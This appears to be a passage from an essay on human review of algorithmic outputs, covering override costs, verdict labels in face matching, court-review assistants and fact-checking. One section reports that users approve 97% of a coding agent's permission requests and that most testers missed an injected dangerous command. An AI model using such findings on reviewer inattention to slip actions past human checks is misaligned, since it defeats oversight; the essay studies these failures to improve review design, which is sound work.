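Disagreeing takes more time than accepting, even when the screen requires no extra steps. Suppose a caseworker must finish 60 cases in an eight-hour day, or one every eight minutes, and each override takes her three minutes longer than an acceptance. Twenty overrides add an hour, so she ends the day seven or eight cases short. Bulk approval widens the gap. If an insurance reviewer can sign fifty proposed denials with one click but has to open a patient's file to reverse any of them, accepting takes her almost no time per case and disagreeing takes several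 minutes.

### A model of the override

Suppose a reviewer thinks an output is wrong with probability p. Overriding it gains her B if it is wrong, because she has fixed an error, and loses her L if it is correct. In both cases she also pays k, the added cost of disagreeing. Her average gain from overriding is

p × B − (1 − p) × L − k

Accepting gains her nothing, so she overrides when

p > (k + L) ÷ (B + L)

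With B = L = 10 and no added burden from disagreeing (k = 0), the reviewer overrides an output whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. Raising k to 4 moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, so she accepts outputs she thinks are 60% likely to be wrong. At k = 10 the threshold reaches 1, and she accepts even outputs she is certain are wrong.

The added burden of disagreeing changes only the decisions in which the reviewer's doubt falls between her old threshold for disagreeing and her new one. If nearly every output seems plainly right or plainly wrong to her, having to fill in a form will change few of her decisions. The burden matters most when she has doubts that she can't confirm.

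B and L are the reviewer's own stakes, which may be much smaller than those of the person the decision is about. An unjustified ankle tag can dominate someone's life for months. But the official who could have prevented it weighs only her own concern about the error against the trouble of explaining herself. Even a small k can therefore leave a very harmful error uncorrected.

Accepting can have a cost too. If it costs j, the threshold becomes

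(L + k − j) ÷ (B + L)

so equal costs on the two sides cancel out. With j = 4 and k = 0 the threshold falls to 0.3, and she overrides outputs that she thinks are probably right.

In signal detection terms, these burdens shift the reviewer's criterion but don't change her sensitivity. A higher k should produce fewer corrections, more undercorrection and less overcorrection.

### Having to supply the right answer

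Beck and colleagues tested this with 2,784 online workers in the United States. They randomly varied three features of the greenhouse-gas task, which made eight versions. Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they pressed "Incorrect", while the rest only had to press the button. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a bonus for accuracy.

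As expected, the typing requirement led participants to make fewer corrections, accept more wrong figures and change fewer correct ones. Beck and colleagues' abstract mentions only the first two effects, which makes the requirement look more harmful than it was. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it (p = 0.028).

Since four of the seven figures that counted were wrong,

change in accuracy = −(4 × change in undercorrection + 3 × change in overcorrection) ÷ 7

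If undercorrection rose by 3 points, for example, overcorrection must have fallen by almost 9 points for accuracy to rise by 2.

The gain in accuracy may not be real. Its p-value of 0.028 is weak evidence because Beck and colleagues made twelve comparisons, covering four outcomes across three manipulations. They also ran a regression that controlled for participants' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time on the task. In that regression, the requirement made no difference to accuracy but still reduced corrections and overcorrection.

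Effort may not be the whole explanation. Participants who have to enter the right figure must first find it in the table, and if it matches the one on the screen, they will realise that the screen was correct. Requiring a replacement figure would then reduce overcorrection by making participants check. It could also increase undercorrection among people who suspected an error but could not work out the right value. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the accounting rules, so many of them would have struggled to supply a replacement.

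According to the model, paying for accuracy should offset part of the added burden of disagreeing. If a bonus doubles both B and L to 20, a k of 4 moves the threshold only to 0.6. In the experiment, the bonus made no meaningful difference to any of the four outcomes, but it was very small. Beck and colleagues promised £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of participants, an average of 7.5 pence per participant, or about a penny for each figure that counted. They suggest that participants may already have been doing their best, in which case a larger bonus would not have helped either.

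The accuracy of the first three figures had no clear effect on how participants treated the later ones. However, among the 1,230 participants who had answered questions about AI and automation a week before the task, those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. In the model, these people would start with a lower p, so fewer outputs would reach their threshold. Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference.

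Each participant checked only ten tables, and Beck and colleagues expect that typing in values could become more burdensome over a longer session. They suggest that organisations wanting to avoid the effect have one group judge whether each output is correct and another fix those flagged as wrong. The first group would then have no extra work to avoid, though the organisation would lose whatever checking the requirement had prompted.

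### Reasons for every decision

Some organisations ask reviewers to write down the reasons for their decisions. If reviewers must do this whether they accept or override the output, the added effort is roughly the same either way and the threshold doesn't change. The requirement can still change decisions if writing a reason makes the reviewer examine the output more closely, which would improve her estimate of p.

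Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested a requirement to give written reasons in a data science course at an American university. Students wrote a short research proposal, and a language model gave them eight suggestions for it. The researchers had designed four to be sound and four to be flawed. One flawed suggestion cited a made-up theory with invented references, and another drew a conclusion that did not follow from the data. All 129 students in the main comparison had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and 64 also had to write a reason for each decision.

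| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The last two measures of judgement, sensitivity (d') and criterion (c), are calculated from the acceptance rates in the first two rows, with "accept" counted as yes. They are approximate because they pool all the students. Sensitivity more than doubled while the criterion moved only a little, so students became better at telling the suggestions apart, not simply more suspicious. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the requirement reduced one kind of error and increased the other.

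Asking for reasons also slowed students down. Among those who did not accept everything, the median time to decide on all eight suggestions rose from about 120 seconds to about 297, or roughly 22 seconds more per suggestion. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time alone might have helped. Being asked for a reason may also have hinted that some suggestions were bad. They reply that students would then have rejected more of the sound suggestions too. That rules out the possibility that students simply became suspicious of every suggestion, but a hint could also have led them to read more carefully.

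Many students gave weak reasons for their decisions. Students accepted the made-up theory with comments such as "extra evidence always nice". Among those who rejected it, only 14 questioned whether it was true, while 24 objected that it contradicted their argument or had nothing to do with it, and 18 of these 24 raised no other objection. A student who rejects an invented theory because it contradicts her argument might well accept one that supports it. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current AI system would normally produce, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary use.

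Tao and colleagues gave a third group the option of accepting all eight suggestions at once, as commercial writing tools often do. Of these 62 students, 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of those who had to decide on each suggestion separately. Removing bulk approval alone would have achieved little here. But with eight suggestions it saves only a few clicks, and it might matter more to someone with hundreds of cases to sign.

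### Reasons only for disagreement

Requiring a reason only for overrides is an ordinary way of making disagreement take more effort than agreement, and designers sometimes do it deliberately. *Protocol to evaluate sequential electronic health record-based strategies to increase genetic testing* (Symecko, Schnoll and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to do this at two gynaecology practices in Pennsylvania. National guidelines recommend genetic testing for some people with a personal or family history of breast or ovarian cancer, but at these practices fewer than 15% of those with only a family history had been tested. If an eligible patient does not respond to messages, the software will prepare an order for genetic counselling, which her doctor can either sign unchanged or decline with a reason.

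Symecko and colleagues hope that requiring doctors to justify a refusal will make them reflect. The requirement will also make refusing more work, which may be desirable if most of the patients the software selects ought to be tested. The protocol contains no results, and the study could not isolate the effect of requiring a reason, because it introduces the requirement and the pre-filled order together and is not randomised.

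The Home Office's IPIC tool has the same one-sided rule, according to Privacy International. It selects immigration records that meet set conditions and recommends an action, which may concern detention, removal from the country or access to services. Privacy International argues in its formal complaint, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), that such "design nudges" and unclear guidance lead officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

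The complaint also covers a tool for people on immigration bail whom the Home Office tracks by GPS. Officials review each case every three months. The tool calculates a harm score, which sets the minimum time a person must wear an ankle tag. It then recommends whether to keep the tag or replace it with a handheld device that requires fingerprints several times a day. The Home Office carried out 1,768 of these reviews in twelve weeks in 2023, when it said it was using the tool in every case.

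The Home Office and Privacy International disagree about what it means to accept a recommendation. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC suggests "what the next immigration action to be considered could be" and saves staff from searching for cases. By this account, accepting a recommendation only starts the work, and an official makes the real decision later. Privacy International argues that human review is so limited in some cases that the tools may in effect be making the decisions, which UK data protection law restricts. Which account is right depends on what officials do after they click "accept", which can't be determined from the wording on the screen.

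Measuring how many decisions the rule about reasons changes would require comparing rejection rates under it with those under a rule that required reasons for both answers or neither. Tao and colleagues' result does not apply here, because their students had to justify acceptances too. Beck and colleagues' experiment is closer, since only rejections required extra typing, but finding a number in a table is a different task from defending a judgement. In Allegheny, workers still overrode about a third of the "mandatory" labels, although getting a supervisor's approval seems more burdensome than writing a reason.

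### When agreeing is embarrassing

Agreeing may also have a downside for reviewers. A radiologist who nearly always follows the software may worry that her colleagues think she adds nothing. The model represents this as a penalty j for accepting the software's recommendation.

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, measured this among 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market. They sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "oven". After each answer, they saw an AI system's choice and could switch to it if it differed from theirs. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and a higher score improved their chances of a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw how many answers each worker got right and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

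Workers whose switching was private switched on 30.5% of images and had an accuracy of 79.1%, while those whose switching was visible switched on 26.2% and had an accuracy of 76.4%. Over 50 images, the visible group made about two fewer switches and gave slightly more than one fewer correct answer, so most of the switches they avoided would have helped them. Even the private group would have done better by adopting the AI's answer every time.

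All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be in the same task with the same AI. Workers in another group also knew she had been assured that they had good records on the platform, but this did not reduce the effect.

Their fear of being marked down seems to have been realistic. Almog later asked some of the workers to rate one another, with a financial incentive to pick the most accurate partners. They penalised each extra switch about a third as much as a wrong answer. In Almog's model, a worker follows the AI when her confidence in her first answer is below the AI's accuracy minus the penalty for switching. With a penalty of a third, that threshold drops from 85% to about 52%. A worker who was 60% sure of her answer would keep it, even though she believed the AI was much more likely to be right.

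People avoid switching even when nobody can reward or punish them for it. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports a companion experiment that gave the same task to 220 people who would learn on a short video call whether they had won a bonus. Half knew that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with the average. The bonus depended only on whether a randomly chosen answer was right, yet this half used the AI 4.5 percentage points less than the other half and was 2.7 points less accurate.

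Managers who monitor how often reviewers agree with a system, to catch those who approve everything, could therefore lead reviewers to disagree somewhat too often. Almog's participants answered before they saw the AI's choice, so every switch was recorded. The effect may be weaker in the many workplaces where the screen shows the output from the start, because no switch is recorded there. Reviewers may also fear blame for departing from a recommendation, which would make them disagree less.

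### Approving an agent's commands

AI agents that write software ask for approval far more often than most decision tools. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the original settings required permission for every file change and command. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic published the figure to support a new default in which separate software checks the commands instead of the user, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly.

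Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. But a high approval rate alone is poor evidence of that. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and two users each approve 97%. One reads every request and rejects the 10 dangerous ones and 20 that would waste time. The other reads nothing and rejects 30 at random, so she will probably miss all 10 dangerous ones.

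The rate also leaves out people who have switched permission checks off. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. About half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some commands automatically, which probably removes many harmless requests from the count.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate with the agent's plans for larger pieces of work, 39% of which users reject. This shows that users don't approve everything they see, but not that they neglect commands, because a plan is easier to disagree with. A programmer may reject a safe and workable plan because she prefers another approach.

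To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous one, without running the command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, an undercorrection rate of about 86%. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

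Refusing a command takes little more effort than approving it, so the k of the model can't easily explain these results. The model assumes that the reviewer already has an opinion about the output, but forming one also takes effort. Suppose a share q of outputs is wrong, and checking one costs her e and shows her for certain whether it is wrong. If she would otherwise accept it unread, checking is worth her while only when

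q × (B − k) > e

With B = 10, k = 0 and e = 0.2, she checks only when more than 2% of outputs are wrong. Raising k to 4 raises that threshold to 3.3%. When disagreeing is harder, reviewers check less as well as correct less, because finding an error is worth less to someone who will have trouble fixing it. A more reliable system also reduces checking because q falls, so after fifty harmless requests, a tester could reasonably conclude that the next one was hardly worth reading.

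The testers were working on practice code, where losing a file would not have mattered to them, so B was probably lower than for a programmer protecting her own project. They may have missed more dangerous commands than ordinary users would. The comparison with the automatic check also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often either the people or the software overcorrected.

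## Verdicts shown before the reviewer has judged

In the cases so far, the screen usually made one answer easier to give than the other. Displaying an answer can also change a reviewer's judgement, even when agreeing and disagreeing take one click each. A verdict label is a displayed answer to the question the reviewer is judging. At an automatic passport gate, for example, software compares the traveller's face with the passport photograph, and a border officer watches the results on a monitor and can overrule them. The officer has to decide whether the two faces belong to the same person, and the monitor already shows the software's answer.

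### Distraction or a changed criterion

A verdict label could affect the officer in two ways. It might draw her attention away from the faces, making her worse at telling true matches from false ones (lower sensitivity, d'). Or she might study the faces just as closely but need less resemblance to call them a match when the label reads "same" and more when it reads "different". That would shift her criterion (c) without changing her sensitivity. Telling officers to look harder might fix the distraction, but it would do little about a shifted criterion.

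Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested such labels on three groups of 30 students. Each student judged 210 pairs of photographs. Only 15 pairs showed different people, because impostors are rare at borders. The label was right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and read "unresolved" for the rest. One group was told to ignore the labels, and another was told to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. The third group was given the same instructions as the second, but saw no wrong labels in the first 140 pairs and received feedback on the first 70, which encouraged them to trust the labels.

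| Group | Fall in accuracy when the label was wrong, same person | Fall in accuracy when the label was wrong, different people |
|---|---|---|
| Told to ignore labels | 9 points | 8 points |
| Told to check carefully | 18 points | 22 points |
| Led to trust labels | 25 points | 39 points |

Each fall is the difference between results on correctly labelled pairs and wrongly labelled ones. Students who were checking carefully recognised 70% of the pairs of different people when the label was right, and 48% when it read "same". Border officers are supposed to check carefully, yet the labels seem to have influenced these students more than those who were trying to ignore them. The evidence for that ordering is thin, because only the difference between the "ignore" and "trust" groups was statistically significant on wrongly labelled pairs. The 39-point fall in the "trust" group is also very uncertain,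 because each student in it saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people.

These results fit both explanations. A distracted student who copies the label will be right when it is right and wrong when it is wrong. A student whose criterion has moved will show the same pattern, but less consistently. To separate the two, researchers have to compare true and false matches that carry the same label. If every pair is labelled "same person", a student who copies the label confirms true and false matches equally often, so her d' is zero. A student who has lowered her criterion confirms more of both than she would without a label, but her d' doesn't change.

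In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) compared how people judged pairs of faces with and without a displayed verdict. They recruited 376 volunteers and analysed the answers of 343, leaving out those who misjudged two easy pairs of celebrities. The volunteers rated 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain these are different people" to "absolutely certain this is the same person". A control group saw no labels. Everyone else saw each pair with either a green "same person" label or an orange "different people" label, and the labels were reversed for half of them.

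| Label | True matches confirmed | False matches confirmed | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The criterion differed by 0.22 between the two labels, while the intervals around the three values of sensitivity (d') overlapped. Howard and colleagues conclude that labels do not reduce attention to the faces. They are probably right about most of the effect, but overlapping intervals do not prove that sensitivity was equal, and the "same person" label may have lowered it slightly.

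Averaged over all the answers, the label moved ratings by 0.39 of a step. The paper's abstract describes the shift as "a full step along the response scale", for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces match, but it was that large only around the middle of the scale, where volunteers were least certain.

Half the volunteers who saw labels believed the labels came from a computer, and the other half believed they came from another person. Volunteers were more likely to distrust other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than a computer's (8%), but the two kinds of label influenced them about equally. When volunteers saw a "same person" label, the share of false matches they confirmed rose by 8.7 percentage points if they believed the label came from a computer and 8.3 if they believed it came from a person. "Automation bias" may be the wrong name for this effect, because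 any prior verdict seems to produce it.

### How much a verdict should count

A shifted criterion is not necessarily a mistake. If a label is usually right, a sensible reviewer gives it some weight, and signal detection theory gives the amount. Suppose that true and false matches are equally common, that both kinds of error are equally bad, and that the label's errors have nothing to do with how alike the faces look to her. Let x be the evidence she gets from the faces, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. The faces alone then give odds of e^(d'x) in favour of a match. A "same person" label that is right with probability r multiplies those odds by r ÷ (1 − r), and a "different people" label divides them by it. She should say yes when the result is above 1, so the best distance between her criteria under the two labels is

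shift in c = 2 × ln(r ÷ (1 − r)) ÷ d'

The best shift is larger when the label is more reliable and smaller when the reviewer is better at judging faces. With labels that are right 95% of the time and a d' of 1.4, the best shift is 4.2. The volunteers shifted by 0.22, which would be best for a label that is right about 54% of the time. The labels in the experiment were right exactly half the time. Nobody had told the volunteers this, but they gave the labels roughly the right weight.

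A reviewer who uses a good label well, however, provides almost no check on it. In the example with 95% reliable labels, the ideal reviewer would accept about 92% of the wrong ones and be right in 95.2% of all cases, only 0.2 points above the label alone. To catch most of the wrong labels without losing accuracy, she would have to be much better at the task. With a d' of 3, she would accept about 30% of the wrong labels and be right in 98% of cases.

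The formula also helps explain why labels have more influence when the faces are hard to see. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the task with 150 people, some of whom saw pairs in which one face had a digitally added mask. The criterion shifted by 0.21 between the two labels without masks and by 0.45 with them. When masked pairs showed two different people, reviewers judged them to be the same person 13% of the time if the pair was labelled "different people" and 33% of the time if it was labelled "same person".

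Masks also cut average sensitivity from about 1.7 to 0.9. According to the formula, a reviewer who trusts the label as much as before should then shift her criterion about 1.8 times as far, and these reviewers shifted theirs about 2.1 times as far. In both conditions, they shifted as if the label were right about 55% of the time. So masks need not have made anyone trust the label more. The same small amount of trust had more influence because reviewers could see less of the faces.

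Distraction may still have contributed. With masks, d' was 1.19 under the "different people" label and 0.67 under "same person", though with about 50 people in the group the intervals again overlap. The reviewers did not seem to notice that masks had made the task harder. Their ratings were just as far from "not sure" with masks as without, although their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 63% and 70%.

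In a second study, Barragan and colleagues told reviewers of masked faces that the software was right either 65% or 95% of the time, although its labels were still random. The criterion shifts were 0.16 and 0.25, smaller than the 0.45 found earlier. Barragan and colleagues recommend making reviewers aware that the software makes errors, but only the shift at 65% was significantly smaller than before, and the comparison is between two groups of people recruited for separate studies. Had the stated figures been true, the best shifts would have been about 1.3 and 5.9, so reviewers responded only slightly to the difference between 65% and 95%.

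A current commercial system would have judged all of these face pairs correctly. When such a system wrongly reports a match, the two people probably look very alike, and a human reviewer will have more trouble telling them apart than the volunteers did with these pairs. Experiments like these may therefore overstate how many real errors border officers would catch.

### Showing evidence without an answer

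Benk and Miller asked whether the shift disappears if the software helps with the evidence but gives no verdict. Their 290 participants, all lay people in Britain, looked at sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a given theme was present. The AI system's recommendations were right 70% of the time. A control group worked without AI, and four other groups each had a different kind of help.

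| Help from the AI | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with other interpretations to explore | −0.21 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. When the recommendation was plain or explained, this threshold, called the criterion, also fell further between the first ten puzzles, which came with feedback, and the last ten, which did not. Benk and Miller call this a "hidden bias" because a designer who measures only accuracy will miss it.

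The explained recommendation had the largest effect, which counts against the idea that explanations make reviewers more critical. An explanation gives reasons for the displayed answer, and a reviewer who finds them plausible may stop looking for reasons against it.

The experiment does not firmly establish that showing a recommendation and showing only evidence have different effects. The estimates for those two groups, −0.19 and −0.09, each have a standard error of 0.06. People shown only evidence also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for those shown a plain recommendation. But their sensitivity improved the most between the two halves, which might justify the extra time in a job that lasts years.

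It is also debatable whether the lower criterion was a bias, since the baseline of 1.16 was very cautious and the recommendations only brought people closer to neutral. These figures also combine puzzles where the AI recommended yes with those where it recommended no, so, as in Dane County, they may understate its influence on individual answers.

The claim that experts are just as susceptible as novices goes beyond the data. It rests on the finding that participants who knew more about such puzzles had higher sensitivity but did not differ in criterion. That finding does not show that recommendations shifted their criterion as much as everyone else's, and even these participants were lay people. Radiologists or forensic examiners, who have years of feedback on their own judgement, may respond differently.

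### Judging before the verdict appears

A designer who wants the reviewer's own opinion can ask for it before displaying the verdict. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) did this in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Their 129 participants saw each pair of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the faces disappeared, the participants gave an answer, saw the system's verdict and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

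| Viewing time | Final accuracy | Answers changed after seeing the verdict | Correct first answers lost when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31% |

The verdict raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, and helped most when people had only 2 seconds to look. People still did far worse than the system alone. Hua and colleagues had expected time pressure to make people accept more of the system's errors, but the differences in the last column were not significant. The system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. In an earlier attempt with an easier set of faces, none of the expected effects was significant.

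People who judged first were still poor at spotting the system's errors. When they disagreed with the system, they switched to its answer about half the time if it was right and about 40% of the time if it was wrong, so they told good advice from bad only slightly better than chance. The procedure may have made this harder than it would be at work, because the faces were gone by the time the verdict appeared and people could not look again. The system's errors were also on the pairs that were hardest for a real face recognition system.

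This experiment also does not show whether judging first is better than seeing the verdict from the start, because all the participants judged before seeing it. The face-matching experiments with labels used different photographs and participants, so their results cannot settle the question either. Judging first lets an organisation measure how often the verdict changes a reviewer's mind, but it takes longer and may make her stick to her first answer.

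An organisation can also combine the two opinions without showing either party the other's. Barragan and colleagues cite research in which averaging people's similarity ratings with an algorithm's, each made separately, improved accuracy. A reviewer who has seen the verdict can no longer give an independent opinion. However, a formula then makes the final decision, which an organisation may not want or may not be allowed to permit.

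Letting reviewers ask for the verdict is a compromise between always showing it and never showing it. When the system was right, participants changed their answer to match it in 30% of the cases where they had rated their first answer a guess, but in only 7% of those where they had rated it definite. This suggests that the system mostly influenced the people who would have been most likely to ask for its verdict.

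Participants in this experiment were often wrong even when they felt sure: of the 3,442 "definitely" answers they gave before seeing the verdict, about 900 were wrong. The verdict led them to correct 214 of those wrong answers and to change 15 right answers to wrong ones. If the screen had shown the verdict only on request, participants who felt sure would presumably not have asked for it. This would have prevented the 15 new errors, but also up to 214 corrections.

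### Recommendations that reviewers can check

A reviewer matching faces can check a verdict only by looking at the same two photographs again. Many other recommendations concern facts that someone can look up, and a recent trial of court work suggests that this difference matters a great deal.

The trial concerned default judgments, which are court rulings against people who did not respond to a claim and are unrelated to interface defaults. Companies that buy unpaid debts file many such claims at the Superior Court of Los Angeles, where only 6% of people sued for debt respond. Court staff spend about four minutes on each request for default judgment, checking over a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment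 and found that 4% had defects that should have ruled out judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

Researchers built an assistant that marks each requirement as "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and quotations from the file. Reviewers can open the page each quotation comes from. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. With the assistant, accuracy in judging the requirements was 5.3 percentage points higher and reviewing took 25.9% less time.

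| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Amount of the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Request matches the original claim | 90% | 91% | 93% |

Every case met the other two requirements, and the assistant raised students' accuracy on these by 2 to 3 points. Much of the improvement came from students wrongly rejecting fewer valid claims. For technical errors that a company can fix by amending its claim, students working alone caught 86% of the cases with such an error but also rejected 31% of those without one. With the assistant, they caught 89% and wrongly rejected 18%, so d' rose from about 1.6 to 2.1.

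That rise could come from copying, because the recommendations were mostly right and a student who copied every one would have had a high d'. In the experiments by Howard and colleagues and Barragan and colleagues, copying could not help because the labels were right only half the time. Comparing the students with the assistant alone gives better evidence of their judgment. Students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes and were slightly more accurate than it was on six of the seven requirements, though their advantage was not statistically significant. In the face-matching result, by contrast, people who were shown a verdict scored 13 points below the system.

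The most likely reason is that checking took much less work than searching. A student working alone has to read through the exhibits to find the date of a last payment, while a student with the assistant opens one page and compares two dates. The gains were clearest for requirements that involve finding a fact. The improvements in accuracy and speed were not significant for the chain of owners, where the reviewer has to reason from one document to the next.

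Worledge and colleagues chose quotations because earlier experiments had found that free-form explanations lead people to accept more wrong recommendations, while explanations that help people check a recommendation against the evidence can reduce this. Benk and Miller's result for explained recommendations is consistent with the finding on free-form explanations. The court trial did not test whether quotations reduce the acceptance of wrong recommendations, because no group saw recommendations without them. The quotations may have helped the students, but a list of the relevant page numbers might have helped as much.

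A quotation also helps reviewers check only what the assistant has found. If the assistant cites a sworn statement of the debtor's address but overlooks another page that contradicts it, a reviewer who opens the link will see that the quotation is accurate and move on. Students caught 68% of the cases with a defective address when they worked without the assistant and 63% when they worked with it. That difference is a single case, so the trial was too small to show whether such errors got through more often.

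A default in the trial's software complicates the comparison. Students had ten minutes per case, after which the software marked any unfinished requirement as "satisfied". Most requirements were satisfied, so the default was usually right, and it probably helped the unassisted students more because they were slower. When it was wrong, it favoured the company over the person being sued.

The students were also more careful than the staff of a busy court. They had over twice as long per case and a checklist that the court does not use. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. An assistant that flags defects might therefore help more in the court than it did in the trial, or overworked staff might accept whatever it recommends. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study in the court.

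### Choosing which predictions to show

A designer could have software show its prediction in some cases, withhold it in others, and decide the rest without a reviewer. There are too many such arrangements to test one by one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a way to find the best one from a single experiment.

In a fact-checking task, people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They were given a link to a Google search and a prediction from GPT-4o, one of the best AI models in 2024. The prediction was a probability, x, that the statement was true. It was calibrated, which means that about 70% of the statements with a prediction of 70% were true.

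The method starts by showing everyone the prediction, a probability x, and recording how often people are right at each value of x. Agarwal and colleagues call this function V(x) and estimate it from 1,501 people who judged 30 statements each. The designer then compares V(x) with the accuracy of following the prediction, and that accuracy is the larger of x and 1 − x. At x = 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for following the prediction. At x = 0.81, they were right about 79% of the time, compared with 81%. People did better than the software only when the prediction was between 0.33 and 0.69. If accuracy is the only goal, the software should decide all the other cases.

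For the cases left to people, whether to show the prediction depends on the shape of V. Suppose half of the statements have a prediction of 0.24 and half 0.81. People who see the predictions are right about 73% and 79% of the time respectively, or 76% on average. If they are told only that about half of the statements are true, V gives an accuracy of about 63%. Showing the predictions gives higher accuracy because V is shaped like a shallow bowl, so the average of its values at two points is higher than its value at their midpoint. If V bulged upwards in the middle instead, it would be better to hide some predictions.

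A bulge could arise if people stopped trying when the prediction was confident. Participants did spend about 40% less time on a statement when the prediction was certain than when it was 50%, but the effect on accuracy was too small to make hiding predictions worthwhile. Agarwal and colleagues cite other research in which people's effort fell so much that they did better with less precise predictions, so their own result may not apply to other tasks.

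They then tested their forecasts on new participants, who judged 40 statements each under five arrangements. Four of these combined showing or hiding the prediction with one of two ways of dividing the work.

| | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People judge every statement | 72.3% | 68.9% |
| Software decides where it is confident | 74.9% | 74.7% |

The forecasts were all within 1.6 points of these results. Hiding the prediction lowered the result by about 3.5 points when people judged everything, but by only a statistically insignificant 0.2 points when the software had already handled the cases it was confident about. Its predictions for the remaining statements were close to 50%, which gives a reviewer very little information.

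The software alone would have been 73.3% accurate, slightly more accurate than people who judged every statement with its prediction displayed. As in the face-matching experiments, participants gave the software too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own information, not to distrust of the AI. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

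The advantage of involving people may not last. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than having the software judge them all. The estimate is for checking statements against Wikipedia. A reviewer with information the software lacks, such as what a family told a caseworker by phone, would have more to add.

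To use the method, a designer needs cases with known answers and must decide what counts as success. The fact-checking experiment treated calling a true statement false as being just as bad as calling a false one true, which would rarely be acceptable in a court or at a border. Agarwal and colleagues show that the same procedure works for other goals, as long as the designer can measure them.

A more restrictive assumption is that people's accuracy depends only on the probability displayed, not on how it is expressed. The data contradict a related part of this assumption. People who saw no prediction were right 1.6 points more often than expected, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for them. The experiment showed every prediction as a number, so it did not test the effect of wording. A designer can therefore use the method to decide in which cases to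 show an 81% chance that a statement is true, but not whether to display it as "81%", "likely true" or "approve".

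## Predictions compared with explicit recommendations

An editor who sees that a statement has an 81% chance of being true still has to decide whether to publish it, which also depends on whether it would be worse to print a false statement or hold back a true one. Whoever turns the prediction into a recommendation such as "publish" has already made that judgment for her, usually without showing it on the screen.

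### From a probability to an action

Suppose a judge must release or jail an arrested person until trial, and p is the probability that this person, if released, will commit a crime or miss a court date (misconduct). Let N be the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved, and M the cost of releasing someone who does not. Release costs p × M on average and jail costs (1 − p) × N, so release is better when

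p < N ÷ (N + M)

For a person with a 20% risk of misconduct, the right recommendation depends on how M compares with N.

| Cost of misconduct (M) | Release if the risk is below | Recommendation at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same as N | 50% | Release |
| 3 times N | 25% | Release |
| 9 times N | 10% | Jail |

A judge who sees only the word "jail" cannot tell whether the person is dangerous or the designer is cautious.

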